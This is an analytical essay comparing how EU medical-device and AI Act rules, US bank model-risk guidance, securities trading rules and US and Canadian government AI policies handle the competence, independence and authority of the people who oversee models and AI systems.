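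*FAQ on Interplay between MDR/IVDR and the AI Act* (2025) explains how the EU's medical device regulations and the AI Act apply together. The Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), made up of member state representatives, and the Artificial Intelligence Board both endorsed it, so it has two numbers, MDCG 2025-6 and AIB 2025-1. It is not legally binding.

The AI Act's "deployer" and the MDR's "user" are different roles. In the mammography example, the radiologist is the user and the hospital is normally the deployer. The MDR requires the manufacturer to consider the radiologist, whereas Article 26 of the AI Act requires the hospital to choose someone competent and give them authority and support. Neither duty replaces the other, since a well-designed display won't help much if the hospital gives a radiologist 20 seconds per examination.

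MDCG treats human oversight as a risk control, subject to the same order of priority as other risk controls in device law, and this can limit the overseer's power. In highly autonomous robotic surgery, a surgeon may be able to override the software at some stages, but the design should not allow intervention in critical parts of the operation if it would leave the patient at risk. The manufacturer would have to work out in its risk assessment when stopping is more dangerous than continuing. Article 14(4)(e) allows for this because it refers to a safe halt.

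The notified body will assess compliance with Article 14 as part of its ordinary assessment of the device, whereas providers of recruitment software check their own compliance. MDCG reads the AI Act as requiring manufacturers to validate their devices with regard to human oversight. It does not specify how, but human factors validation would be an obvious way. A manufacturer could add tasks based on Article 14(4), such as asking radiologists to explain a score or including cases in which the software is wrong. It could then observe whether users have the abilities listed in the Act, though only in a sample of users.

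One question in the document is whether manufacturers must define minimum AI training for radiologists and medical physics experts, so that they understand the risks of diagnostic software. MDCG answers that manufacturers must ensure training "when appropriate" as part of risk management, and should advise on education and training that would give a "sufficient understanding" of how to interpret the output. The answer doesn't specify training hours, a syllabus or a test. It relies partly on the original Article 4 on AI literacy, which the legislators have since softened.

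According to *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), an article from the German electrical engineering association VDE, the planned European standard EN 18229-1 will cover the information that providers put in their instructions for use. This would include competence requirements for the people whom a deployer designates as overseers. If the final standard keeps these requirements, a hospital could find in the instructions for use both the qualifications that the MDR requires the manufacturer to state and the skills expected of an overseer under the AI Act.

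The MDR lets health institutions make and use their own devices under certain conditions without a notified body, and MDCG concludes that such AI devices are not high-risk under the AI Act. A university hospital that builds its own mammography software would therefore have no duty under Article 26 of the Act to assign a competent overseer, while a smaller hospital that buys a certified product would. The people who built the software may know it very well, but they are not necessarily the ones who read the images. The MDCG and the AI Board have promised further guidance on such devices.

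### The proposed reform of device law

During the negotiations on the Digital Omnibus, the European Parliament wanted to move medical devices from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I, where few of the Act's articles apply. The move might have removed the hospital's duty before it took effect. The campaign group Health Action International objected in *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) that devices would keep the label "high-risk" without meaningful high-risk obligations. The final deal left them in Section A. In its newsletter *AI Act deal lands* (2026), the industry association MedTech Europe said it was disappointed that industrial AI had secured an exemption and medical devices had not. It had argued for a single route to compliance through the device regulations.

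The European Commission's *Proposal for a regulation to simplify rules* (2025), a separate bill published that December, would make the same change. It would amend the MDR, the regulation on in vitro diagnostics and Annex I of the AI Act. The Commission could then add AI requirements to the device rules through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation. When doing so, it would have to "take into account" Chapter III, Section 2 of the AI Act.

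That section contains Article 14, on designing systems for oversight, but not Article 26, on assigning competent overseers. So even if the Commission copied the whole section, manufacturers would have to build software that a radiologist can oversee, but hospitals would have no corresponding duty to assign a competent radiologist. The rules for machinery have the same gap.

The German Medical Association (2026) criticised the bill on this ground in a position paper. It pointed out that the MDR has no concept of a deployer and argued that the change would leave responsibilities undefined. It wants the Commission to "include" the AI Act's requirements rather than take them into account, and to refer explicitly to human oversight and deployers' obligations. It also asks that devices stay under the AI Act until replacement rules are in force, since otherwise neither set of requirements might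 apply for a time.

The association bases its case partly on doctors' responsibility for the whole process of diagnosis and treatment, which it believes they cannot delegate to AI. Supporters of the reform could argue from the same responsibility that professional duties already protect patients and that a second set of rules mainly adds paperwork. But a professional duty does not give a radiologist enough time, training on the particular software or the authority to switch it off. Those depend on the hospital, and Article 26 is the provision that addresses it. National law would fill some of the gap, though how much differs between countries.

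The Parliament's public health committee voted on the bill on 3 December 2026. According to *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*, from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, the committee kept most of the Commission's proposal but made some changes. The TÜV-Verband, which represents German inspection companies, warned the same day that exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients. The member states adopted their position in the Council on 8 December. In *Medizinprodukte*, the TÜV-Verband welcomed some progress but criticised reduced safety requirements for AI. Some of its members earn money by certifying devices, so it has an interest in keeping independent checks.

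The Parliament and the Council still have to agree on a final text. Under the current law, which stands until a new one takes effect, Article 26 is due to apply to hospitals from August 2028. Taylor Wessing notes that the single route industry wants from the reform will also depend on delegated acts and standards being ready by then.

### Counting mammograms in the United States

US law regulates the people who read mammograms much more closely. Under the Mammography Quality Standards Act of 1992, the FDA sets numerical requirements for the *interpreting physician*, the doctor who reads the images. The main figures in the rules, as amended in 2023, are as follows.

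| Stage | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Before qualifying | A medical licence; certification by a recognised specialist board or at least three months of formal training in mammography; 60 hours of medical education in mammography; 240 examinations read under direct supervision, normally within the previous six months |
| To stay qualified | 960 examinations read over 24 months, and 15 units of continuing education over 36 months |
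| Before using a new type of mammography independently | 8 hours of training in it |
| After falling below 960 examinations | Supervised reading of 240 examinations, or of enough to bring the total back to 960, whichever is fewer |

An inspector can check all of these requirements from records, and nothing in the AI Act is as definite. A doctor who has read only 700 examinations in two years does not qualify, however skilled, and must read under supervision before working independently again. The requirements combine a credential with prescribed training and practice, but none of them measures whether the doctor's readings were correct.

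The FDA wrote most of these requirements in the 1990s, for doctors reading images themselves. An examination counts towards the required 960 whether or not the doctor saw an AI result before forming an opinion. The 8 hours of training do not seem to apply when a clinic introduces AI software, because they concern new technologies for taking X-ray images of the breast.

The larger difficulty is that cancers are rare in screening. Suppose there are 5 cancers in every 1,000 examinations, and that the software misses 10% of them and marks 10% of all examinations as suspicious. A doctor who reads 960 examinations in two years will see about 5 cancers, and the software will miss about one every four years. In those two years it will also mark about 96 examinations, of which about 92 will be false alarms. The doctor therefore gets hardly any practice in catching cancers the software misses, despite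 plenty in dismissing false alarms. The doctor may also learn of a miss only much later, when the patient develops symptoms.

The requirement does have some value for oversight. Doctors can catch a cancer that software missed only if they can read a mammogram without help, and regular reading probably helps maintain that skill. The requirement could also discourage clinics from giving too much of the work to software. If software set aside the clearly normal examinations and doctors read only the rest, some doctors would no longer reach 960.

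The rules also require each facility to audit its outcomes at least once a year, both overall and for each interpreting physician. The facility compares positive readings with later biopsy results and calculates the cancer detection rate, the share of patients recalled for further tests, and the share of positive readings that turn out to be cancer. The rules set no minimum score, but a facility can see whether one doctor recalls three times as many patients as the others.

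For a doctor near the minimum volume, the cancer detection rate is very uncertain. With 480 examinations a year and the same cancer rate, the expected number of cancers is 2.4. If cancers occur at random, a doctor who never misses one still has about a 9% chance of finding none in a given year and a 10% chance of finding five or more. Pooling several years of results would reduce the uncertainty, but by then the clinic may have replaced the software.

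The audit also measures the doctor and the software together. If the software is good, a doctor who accepts all its results will have good figures, and the audit will not show that the doctor never checked them. To measure the doctor separately, the clinic would need to record the doctor's opinion before revealing the software's result, or run a seeded-error test.

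## Banking and trading: expert challenge of models and licensed staff

US bank supervisors treat models separately from the staff who use them, whereas a mammography clinic's yearly audit measures the doctor and the software together. Since 2011, the supervisors have advised banks to have objective experts examine their models and get faulty ones changed. They have written much less about the employees who act on a model's results.

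### Who examines a bank's model

In banking, a model is a method that turns data into a quantitative estimate, such as the probability that a borrower will default or the value of a bond that nobody has traded for a month. *Model risk* is the potential for "adverse financial consequences associated with models", according to the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*. The risk arises because the model may be wrong, or a bank may use a sound model for the wrong purpose. For example, a default model built on data about salaried borrowers could produce misleading estimates when a bank applies it to the self-employed.

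Suppose a bank uses a model to estimate default risk on personal loans. A *developer* chooses the data and method and builds the model. The model's *users* include the loan officers who see an estimate for each applicant. A *validator* tests whether the model performs as expected and identifies its limitations. An *internal auditor* checks whether the bank manages its models rigorously, which includes checking the validator's work. The loan officer and the validator are both overseers in a broad sense, but the officer reviews individual estimates and the validator examines the model itself.

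The validator can find errors that the officer has almost no chance of noticing. If the model predicts a 5% default rate for 2,000 loans, the bank should expect about 100 defaults. If defaults were independent, the standard deviation would be √(2,000 × 0.05 × 0.95), or about 10. If 130 borrowers default, that is three standard deviations above the expected number, and the validator has good reason to investigate. Defaults are not independent, because a recession causes many at once, so the validator would also have to rule out a bad year. An officer who handled 40 of those loans would expect two defaults and might see three, a difference too small to suggest an error.

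The 2011 guidance warned that model users are less likely to challenge a result that benefits them. For example, a trader whose bonus depends on the value of a bond portfolio has little incentive to report that the bank's model values the bonds too highly. The guidance remains in *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2024), from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), another federal banking agency.

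### Effective challenge in the 2026 guidance

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the FDIC and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, replaced the 2011 guidance, known as SR 11-7. The new guidance is known as SR 26-2, after the number of the Federal Reserve's covering letter. According to that letter, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), the agencies aimed to clarify the principles and suit them to each bank's size, complexity and use of models.

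Both versions call for effective challenge by objective experts. In the 2026 text, this challenge runs from a model's development through monitoring, and the people who do it should have three qualities.

The first is appropriate expertise. The agencies mention technical knowledge and modelling expertise but no degree, licence, course or minimum experience. A bank could therefore employ a statistician with a doctorate or someone who learned the work at the bank, but it would have to judge for itself whether that person can analyse the model.

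Challengers also need enough independence to stay objective. A developer who has spent a year on a default model may find it hard to look for reasons to reject it. The agencies do not require a separate validation department. They say the quality of validation depends on how rigorous and effective the review is, rather than on how the bank is organised. This suits a bank where only two people understand the model, but it also gives an examiner less to check, because a reporting line is easier to verify than a reviewer's objectivity.

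Finally, challengers need enough standing and influence in the organisation to bring about change. An analyst who finds the excess of 30 defaults but can only attach a memo to the file does not provide effective challenge, however good the analysis.

To validate a model, the validator assesses whether its design, assumptions and data make sense, compares its outputs with what later happened, and monitors whether it still performs as expected when customers or markets change. The bank generally does this before first using the model. If it has an urgent business need, it can use the model before validation, but should then pay more attention to the model's limitations, tell the people concerned and consider controls such as limits on use.

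The guidance covers the competence of users in much less detail. It states that effective use "depends on a clear understanding of a model's limitations", and that users benefit from communicating those limitations and supplementing the output with other information. It does not explain how a bank should establish that a loan officer has this understanding.

### What the agencies dropped from the 2011 version

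SR 11-7 based effective challenge on "incentives, competence, and influence". Independence was one way to get the incentives right, as was tying pay and performance reviews to the quality of validation. In 2026 independence became one of the three main qualities, and the advice on pay disappeared.

The older text was also more specific about validators. They needed technical skill and significant familiarity with the business that used the model. A validator who knows the mathematics but not consumer lending might miss that the bank has begun offering loans through car dealers, whose customers differ from those in the data. Validators were also to have "explicit authority" to challenge developers and users and to escalate their findings. Their superiors needed enough influence to ensure that the bank dealt with the findings promptly.

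According to the FDIC's text, a bank could demonstrate this influence through "a pattern of actual instances" in which validation had changed a model or its use. An examiner could ask for a list of those instances. A short list would be ambiguous, since the validators might be weak or the models might be good, but a bank whose validators had found 40 serious problems and changed nothing would have had difficulty explaining why. The new text does not include this indicator.

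The agencies used to ask internal auditors to evaluate the "objectivity, competence, and organizational standing" of the main validators. Under SR 26-2, if a bank uses internal audit to assess its practices, the auditor generally evaluates whether they are rigorous and effective and whether the bank follows its policies. An auditor might still consider a validator's competence, but the agencies no longer explicitly ask for this. They also removed the advice that a bank using outside validators should have someone in-house who can understand and evaluate their results.

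The new guidance also omits two SR 11-7 provisions on what banks do after a model goes into use. SR 11-7 called for a review of each model at least once a year, whereas the new guidance lets the frequency vary. SR 11-7 also called for banks to analyse *overrides*, in which users ignore, alter or reverse the model's output, and to track how those decisions turned out. Suppose loan officers approve 200 applicants whom the model would refuse, and the model predicts that 40 of them (20%) will default. If only 18 do, the officers probably noticed something the model did not capture.

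The agencies wanted override data mainly to assess the model, because frequent or successful overrides can indicate that it needs revision. A bank could also use the data to learn something about its officers' judgment without setting up a special test. But the data are incomplete, because when an officer refuses someone the model would have accepted, the bank never learns whether that person would have repaid.

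There is a reasonable case for SR 26-2's shorter text, which lets banks concentrate on models with larger consequences. An annual review of a model that affects few decisions takes up validators' time, and a bank that must document every step may examine its riskiest model no more closely than the others. But the agencies removed nearly everything an outsider could have used to judge a validator's competence or influence. A bank may keep the practices that the removed passages described, and a large one with an established validation department probably will keep many of them.

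### How this compares with the AI Act

Two of the three qualities have rough equivalents in Article 26(2) of the AI Act, the duty to assign a competent overseer.

| | SR 11-7 (2011, replaced) | SR 26-2 (2026) | AI Act, Article 26(2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and skill | Competence, including familiarity with the business | Appropriate expertise | Necessary competence and training |
| Freedom from conflicts of interest | Incentives, supported by separation and pay | Sufficient independence | No equivalent |
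| Power | Influence, including explicit authority | Standing and influence to bring about change | Necessary authority, and support |
| What the person examines | The model | The model | The system in use, including its outputs |

The main requirement that effective challenge adds to the AI Act's is independence. Under the Act, a bank could assign a loan officer to oversee a credit-scoring system even if the officer earned a commission on every approved loan. The officer might be well trained and free to overrule the score, but would have a financial reason to accept high scores and question low ones. Baum and Laux propose an independent overseer at another level of the organisation, which would bring the Act's oversight closer to effective challenge.

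A validator also has a different power from an overseer under the AI Act. The overseer should be able to disregard one applicant's score or stop the system, while the validator should be able to get the model changed, which affects every later applicant. The validator has no particular role in correcting a refusal already sent, and if the model misreads one applicant's income, will probably never see the case. Effective challenge therefore doesn't remove the need for someone who can judge individual outputs.

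Article 26(2) is also binding, whereas SR 26-2 describes its qualities as sound practice.

### What force the guidance has

SR 26-2 "does not set forth enforceable standards or prescriptive requirements", and a bank will not face supervisory criticism for failing to comply with it. An examiner therefore can't criticise a bank merely because its validators lack the expertise described in the guidance.

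A footnote limits this freedom by allowing supervisors to act on violations of law or on "unsafe or unsound practices stemming from insufficient management of model risk". For example, a bank could face action for an unsafe practice if it lost a large sum because nobody competent had examined its pricing model. But the examiner would have to show a legal violation or a danger to the bank, because missing expertise alone would not be enough. If a bank refused loans to creditworthy people in one district, it might suffer little financial harm, so the better ground for action would probably be a breach of fair lending or consumer protection law.

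The status of SR 11-7 was less clear. It too was called guidance. But *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion piece in American Banker, says the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that it was a rule. Banks had good reason to treat it as a rule if they expected examiners to do the same.

The agencies expect SR 26-2 to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in total assets. It may also be relevant to smaller banks that have many complex models or activities outside traditional community banking. The guidance also narrows the definition of a model to a "complex" quantitative method based on statistical, economic or financial theory. This excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic and fixed rules not based on such theory.

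### Generative AI and the OCC's framework for examiners

SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", but it still covers other AI models. It therefore applies to a machine-learning model that estimates default risk from 50 variables but not to a language model that reads an applicant's bank statements and writes a recommendation, even though the loan officer may find the language model harder to check. Banks should choose controls for excluded systems under their general risk management.

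The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the guidance, said the agencies planned to issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk and banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. In July, *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), by the consultancy Charles River Associates, still described the request as planned. The agencies do not appear to have published the request by early December.

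Meanwhile, PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), citing Reuters, reported in June that regulators had begun to ask about AI in routine bank examinations. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, many of which have far less than $30 billion in assets. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reported that the agencies' umbrella group published questions, documents and risk tiers in September that examiners may use.

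The OCC went further on 4 November, when its bulletin *Super Intelligence* (2026) announced a framework for the agency's own examiners. "Super intelligence" is the current administration's term for AI in general. The framework mainly covers the generative and agentic systems that SR 26-2 leaves out. The OCC (2026) prepared it with the help of AI, and a person then reviewed, edited and approved it.

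It bases the strength of controls on what could go wrong and how much the system can do by itself, rather than on technical sophistication. A simple rules-based agent that can start payments may therefore need more human oversight than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes two arrangements for oversight. A "human in the loop" reviews and approves an output or action before the bank uses it. A "human on the loop" actively monitors the system and has the authority and "practical ability" to intervene. The requirement of practical ability is useful because a person with a stop button can do little if an agent completes 300 payments before the alert appears. But the summary of these controls mentions no skills or training for either person. The framework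 also creates no enforceable standards or new expectations for banks, so its effect will depend on what examiners ask.

### Staff skills in the UK, Canada and Singapore

Supervisors elsewhere have attached more of the responsibility to identifiable people or extended it to more kinds of AI. The UK Prudential Regulation Authority's *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), known as SS1/23, covers UK banks, building societies and certain investment firms that have permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. The version that took effect in May 2024 has five principles, one of them on independent validation.

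The 2023 version of SS1/23 also makes a named senior manager accountable for the bank's overall framework for model risk. This person should have suitable skills and experience, and enough authority and resources to make the framework work. Under the UK's regime for senior managers, the regulators approve such people before they take up their posts. SR 26-2 has no such check on an individual. The approved manager may be several levels above anyone who tests a model, though. The Prudential Regulation Authority has since updated SS1/23, so the current wording may differ.

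Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) published the final version of its Guideline E-23 in September 2025. The guideline takes effect on 1 May 2027 and covers federally regulated banks, insurers and trust companies. Its definition of a model expressly includes AI and machine learning, and it has no exclusion like the American one. It separates the developer's role from those of the reviewer and approver, and OSFI expects institutions to provide adequate resources and suitable skills for this work. OSFI also encourages teams with several kinds of expertise, which makes sense for language models because their failures may be legal or linguistic as well as statistical.

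In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) opened a consultation on AI risk management guidelines for all financial institutions. The guidelines cover generative AI and AI agents. In the draft, human oversight is one of the controls over an AI system's life cycle, and institutions should have the capabilities and capacity that their use of AI requires. A small insurer with one chatbot would need less of both than a bank that trades with AI.

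All three are open standards that use words like "suitable" and "adequate" where the AI Act uses "necessary". The Canadian and Singaporean texts at least apply to generative systems, for which competent examiners are hardest to find. None of the three sets an examination or a minimum score for the people who check models.

### A licence to design trading algorithms

US securities regulation does include an examination, for people registering as securities traders. Since January 2017, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry body that oversees brokers, has required some staff of its member firms to register this way if they work on *algorithmic trading strategies*, which are automated systems that generate or route orders to buy and sell. The requirement covers those primarily responsible for designing, developing or significantly modifying a strategy for shares and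 some related securities, and those who supervise that work day to day.

To register, they must pass the Series 57, the Securities Trader Representative exam, and a general introductory exam on the securities industry. The Series 57 has 50 scored multiple-choice questions and a pass mark of 70%. Forty-one of the questions cover trading activities, including rules on handling orders, short selling and market manipulation. The other nine cover records, trade reporting and settlement.

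The exam gives firms a result that an inspector can check, and it covers relevant knowledge. A programmer who does not know what counts as manipulation could write a profitable strategy that breaks the law. FINRA wanted to ensure that someone at the firm knows both the strategy and its technical implementation well enough to judge whether the result complies with the rules. The exam tests only part of this, because candidates do not read code, watch a live system for faults or decide when to switch it off.

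The trading firm Knight Capital's losses on 1 August 2012 show how different those skills are. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order, Knight had installed new software on seven of its eight servers, and the eighth still contained old code that the update reactivated. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error, but the emails were not designed as alerts and staff did not act on them. Knight's computers then sent millions of unintended orders. Better knowledge of short-selling rules would not have helped staff find the faulty server. While trying to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which activated the old code there too. Knight lost more than $460 million, most of it from about 45 minutes of trading.

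FINRA's requirement also depends on whether someone designs, develops or significantly modifies a strategy, rather than on whether they monitor it. Someone who only monitors a strategy bought from another company does not need to register on that ground, though they may have to register for another reason, such as trading for customers. The requirement is therefore not aimed at the person most likely to be at the screen when a purchased algorithm fails.

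### The EU's rules for trading staff

The EU regulates the monitoring more directly and has no common exam. Its rules are in Delegated Regulation 2017/589, which supplements MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment services. Firms that trade by algorithm must employ enough staff with the skills to manage their systems and with sufficient technical knowledge of the systems and algorithms, how to monitor and test them, the trading strategies, and the firm's legal obligations.

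Each firm must define the necessary skills itself. New staff can have them already or acquire them through training, and the firm must then keep the skills up to date and evaluate them regularly. The regulation does not specify how to evaluate them, so one firm might test staff by simulating a runaway algorithm, while another might have a manager fill in a form once a year.

Risk and compliance staff must have enough knowledge of algorithmic trading, the skill to follow up automatic alerts, and enough authority to challenge the traders when an algorithm causes disorderly markets or raises suspicions of market abuse. This requirement resembles effective challenge, but it applies to live trading and is binding. Compliance staff must also either be able to use the *kill functionality*, which cancels a firm's outstanding orders in an emergency, or be able at all times to reach the people who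 can.

During trading hours, the trader in charge and a risk control function independent of the traders both monitor the algorithms in real time. Alerts must appear within five seconds of the event. Because the software can send hundreds of orders a second before an alert appears, the regulation also requires automatic limits on orders before they reach the market.

The UK, which inherited these rules, also requires firms to assess some of the individuals. Under the Financial Conduct Authority's rules, a firm must certify each year that certain staff in algorithmic trading are fit and proper, taking account of their competence and training. These staff include people who approve the deployment of a trading algorithm and those who monitor whether it still complies with the firm's obligations. Unlike FINRA's exam, certification covers the people who monitor the algorithm, but the firm issues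 the certificate itself and also needs to fill the job. In July 2025 the Treasury proposed removing the certification regime from statute so that regulators could replace it with a lighter one.

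## Government purchasing and use: competence as a condition of contract or deployment

A government that uses AI in its own offices can influence its staff's competence more directly than bank and trading supervisors, who have to influence people who work for someone else. When it buys a system, it can require the supplier to provide training, documentation and a way to override it. It can also bar an office from using the system until the staff are ready.

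Suppose a benefits agency buys software that reads disability claims and recommends whether each claimant qualifies. A caseworker sees the recommendation and decides. The contract can oblige the supplier to run a two-day course, but it does not bind the caseworkers who attend. An internal rule can bind them, but the agency then judges its own readiness, often after it has paid for the software and while claims are piling up. The agency also needs the supplier's help, because it can't teach caseworkers about errors that the supplier never documented.

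### Training and assessment of operators in US agencies

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets management policy for US federal agencies, issued two memoranda on AI on 3 April 2025. The one on how agencies use AI is M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025). Its strictest rules apply to *high-impact AI*, whose output serves as "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on matters such as civil rights, employment, or health and safety. OMB presumes that AI is high-impact when it is used in this way to decide claims for critical federal benefits.

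The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) requires federal agencies to follow seven minimum practices for high-impact AI. One is to ensure "sufficient and periodic training, assessment, and oversight for operators", OMB's term for overseers, so that they can interpret the output, act on it and manage the risks. The training should be specific to the system and to how the agency uses it, so general training in AI would not be enough.

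OMB's assessment requirement goes further than the AI Act, which requires competence and training but does not tell deployers to assess anyone. However, OMB sets no method or pass mark, so a ten-question quiz after a training video might count.

A separate practice requires human oversight, intervention and accountability "suitable for high-impact use cases", with a fail-safe where practicable. OMB accepts that human approval is the wrong control for a safety mechanism that must act immediately to prevent harm, but the agency must still work out who is accountable for that mechanism.

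Before deployment, the agency must test the system and complete an impact assessment. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system reviews the assessment, and the official who accepts the risk signs it. The assessment must cover matters such as the system's purpose, data, costs and effects on people's rights, but it need not cover the operators' competence. So an official could sign a complete assessment without learning whether any caseworker can use the software.

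Each agency's chief AI officer oversees compliance, and OMB can ask for reports. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document that they follow the practices. If a high-impact use does not comply, the agency must "safely discontinue" it. This is a stronger consequence than a fine on paper, because the benefits agency would have to switch off its software if the caseworkers had no training. But the agency itself has to find that it is not complying, and its chief AI officer is also responsible for promoting the adoption of AI. The memorandum creates no rights for the public, so a claimant could not enforce the training rule in court and would have to rely on an appeal or human review of the decision, which M-25-21 requires agencies to offer when appropriate.

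### Waivers and pilot programmes

A chief AI officer can waive any of the minimum practices, including operator training, for a specific system. The officer must determine in writing, after a risk assessment of that system and its context, that the practice would increase overall risks to safety or rights or would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". Training caseworkers seems unlikely to make the public less safe, so an agency would more likely use the second ground. After a hurricane, for example, it might need to process emergency claims before it could train anyone.

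The officer cannot delegate this decision, must certify each year that the waiver is still valid, and must report it to OMB within 30 days. The agency must also publish a summary with its reasons, so waivers appear in agencies' published compliance records.

Pilot programmes are exempt from the minimum practices without a waiver if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies them. The agency must still follow the practices where practicable and let people opt in or out when possible. OMB sets no numerical limits for "limited", so a six-month pilot with 5,000 disability claims might qualify, although its caseworkers would need training as much as those in a permanent programme.

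### How a human reviewer can take a system out of the rules

The phrase "a principal basis" matters more than the waivers, because an agency needs no waiver for a system that is not high-impact. M-25-21 states that AI can be high-impact whether or not a human oversees the decision. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal personnel policy, explained how it applies the phrase to recruitment. Under *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (Kupor, 2026), the output is generally not a principal basis if an official independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the reasoning and adopts the result. The official's review then supplies the justification for the decision.

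OPM applies this test to tools that screen CVs, recommend rejecting applicants or rank them. All three are presumed high-impact, but an agency can rebut the presumption by documenting that the official looks at the whole application and uses it to justify the decision. The agency should treat a tool as high-impact if officials merely approve its output, record a reason that restates the software's reason, or cannot trace its score to the agency's criteria and the applicant's answers.

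Kupor presents these as OPM's views, developed in consultation with OMB, and leaves each agency to make its own determination. OPM's chief information officer, Adam Starr, said "overly cautious" agencies had been treating any use of AI in hiring as high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, told FedScoop that a tool can strongly affect an outcome and still not be covered by the safeguards. He considered software that assesses individual candidates the most striking example.

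The test also assumes that the official is competent. A tool leaves the high-impact category because a capable official reviews its output independently, but M-25-21 then no longer requires the agency to train or assess that official. An agency could avoid this circularity by asking for evidence of the official's ability before accepting that the review is independent, but OPM asks only for evidence of how the official reached the decision.

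Independent review also takes time. If an official needs ten minutes to read an application properly, 400 applications take about 67 hours. Officials at an agency that bought the software to save most of those hours will be tempted to read the summaries instead, and the tool should then be classified as high-impact. OPM expects agencies to check accuracy by sampling, with particular attention to decisions that would eliminate an applicant. Its model wording also commits the agency to revisit its determination of whether the tool is high-impact if audits show that the review is not working. If agencies carry out these checks, they could find cases where officials accept the tool's output without reviewing the applications themselves.

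In the EU, by contrast, the same software would stay high-risk despite the human review, and the duty to assign a competent overseer would remain.

### What US contracts require from suppliers

OMB's second memorandum, M-25-22, covers purchasing. It applies to contracts from solicitations issued on or after 30 September 2025, and to renewals from that date. It does not cover common commercial products with AI embedded in them, such as a word processor that suggests text. According to Vought (2025), in *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, the agency should identify likely high-impact uses at the start and tell bidders, when practicable, what documentation it will need. (A footnote describes high-impact AI as "the primary basis" for a decision, which is narrower than "a principal basis". Since the same footnote adopts the meaning in M-25-21, the broader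 wording presumably prevails.)

The contract must ensure compliance with the minimum practices of M-25-21 and let the agency evaluate the system regularly, for example every quarter. For an independent evaluation, the agency must use its own data, which should resemble real cases and stay hidden from the supplier. The benefits agency could run 500 past claims through the software and compare its recommendations with experienced caseworkers' decisions. The comparison would show which kinds of claim the software gets wrong, which new caseworkers need to learn.

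M-25-22 has no separate term requiring the supplier to train operators. An agency could argue that the general duty to ensure compliance covers training, but a supplier that had not included the price of a course in its bid would probably disagree. The agency would be safer specifying the course, the number of staff and the training materials before bidding begins.

In March 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the federal government, released a draft standard contract clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The draft would have required contractors to give the government "a means" to implement human oversight, intervention and traceability. A system that reasoned in several steps or retrieved documents would have had to summarise those steps, explain why it chose a particular model, and link to its sources.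 A caseworker could then have seen which medical report the software relied on and opened it.

After industry objected, GSA narrowed the clause in June to large language models that process government data (Crowell & Moring, *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*, 2026). GSA released the final version in the autumn, effective 19 October 2026. It was issued as a deviation from GSA's regulations, so it remains policy until the agency rescinds it or completes a formal rulemaking. Will's account of the final terms, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026), does not mention the oversight requirement from March. An agency that wants a trace of the software's steps would be wise to request one in its own order.

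Some of the final terms still help overseers. Contractors must report within seven days any change that materially increases bias, weakens safeguards or degrades performance. Such a notice could give the benefits agency a reason to retrain caseworkers, whose knowledge of the software's errors may be out of date. The government can test the model and suspend its use at any time. Contractors must also supply guidance, documentation and technical capability where compliance depends on how the agency configures the model, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. The clause does not apply to disability software that uses a conventional statistical model instead of a language model, but M-25-22 does.

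### Canada: one benefits system at two impact levels

Canada's requirements vary with the effect a system has on people. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* binds federal departments and covers systems that assist an officer as well as those that decide alone. The secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* expressly includes cases where an officer makes the final decision, so a department can't use the OPM argument to avoid the directive.

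The department first completes an online questionnaire about the system's design, data and effects. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the answers produce a percentage score that determines the system's impact level, from 1 to 4. Level 1 covers scores up to 25%, level 2 up to 50%, level 3 up to 75% and level 4 anything higher. Appendix C of the directive lists what each level requires.

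Suppose a department buys software to assess applications for a one-off winter heating grant, and the questionnaire gives a score of 40%. A year later, it wants to use the same software for a long-term disability benefit. A wrong refusal now costs someone their income for months, and a new assessment gives 58%. Under the directive as it stood in 2024, the requirements would change as follows.

| Requirement | Heating grant (level 2) | Disability benefit (level 3) |
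|---|---|---|
| Peer review | At least one qualified expert | At least one qualified expert |
| Human involvement | The software can decide without direct human involvement | A person makes the final decision |
| Training | Documentation on the system's design and functionality | The same documentation, and completed training courses |
| Approval to operate | No special approval | Approval by the department's deputy head |

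At level 4, the department would need at least two experts, recurring training courses, a way to verify that staff had completed them, and approval from the Treasury Board. Even at this level, the directive doesn't require the department to check what staff can do after the training, although the stated purpose of training at every level is to enable employees to review, explain and oversee the system.

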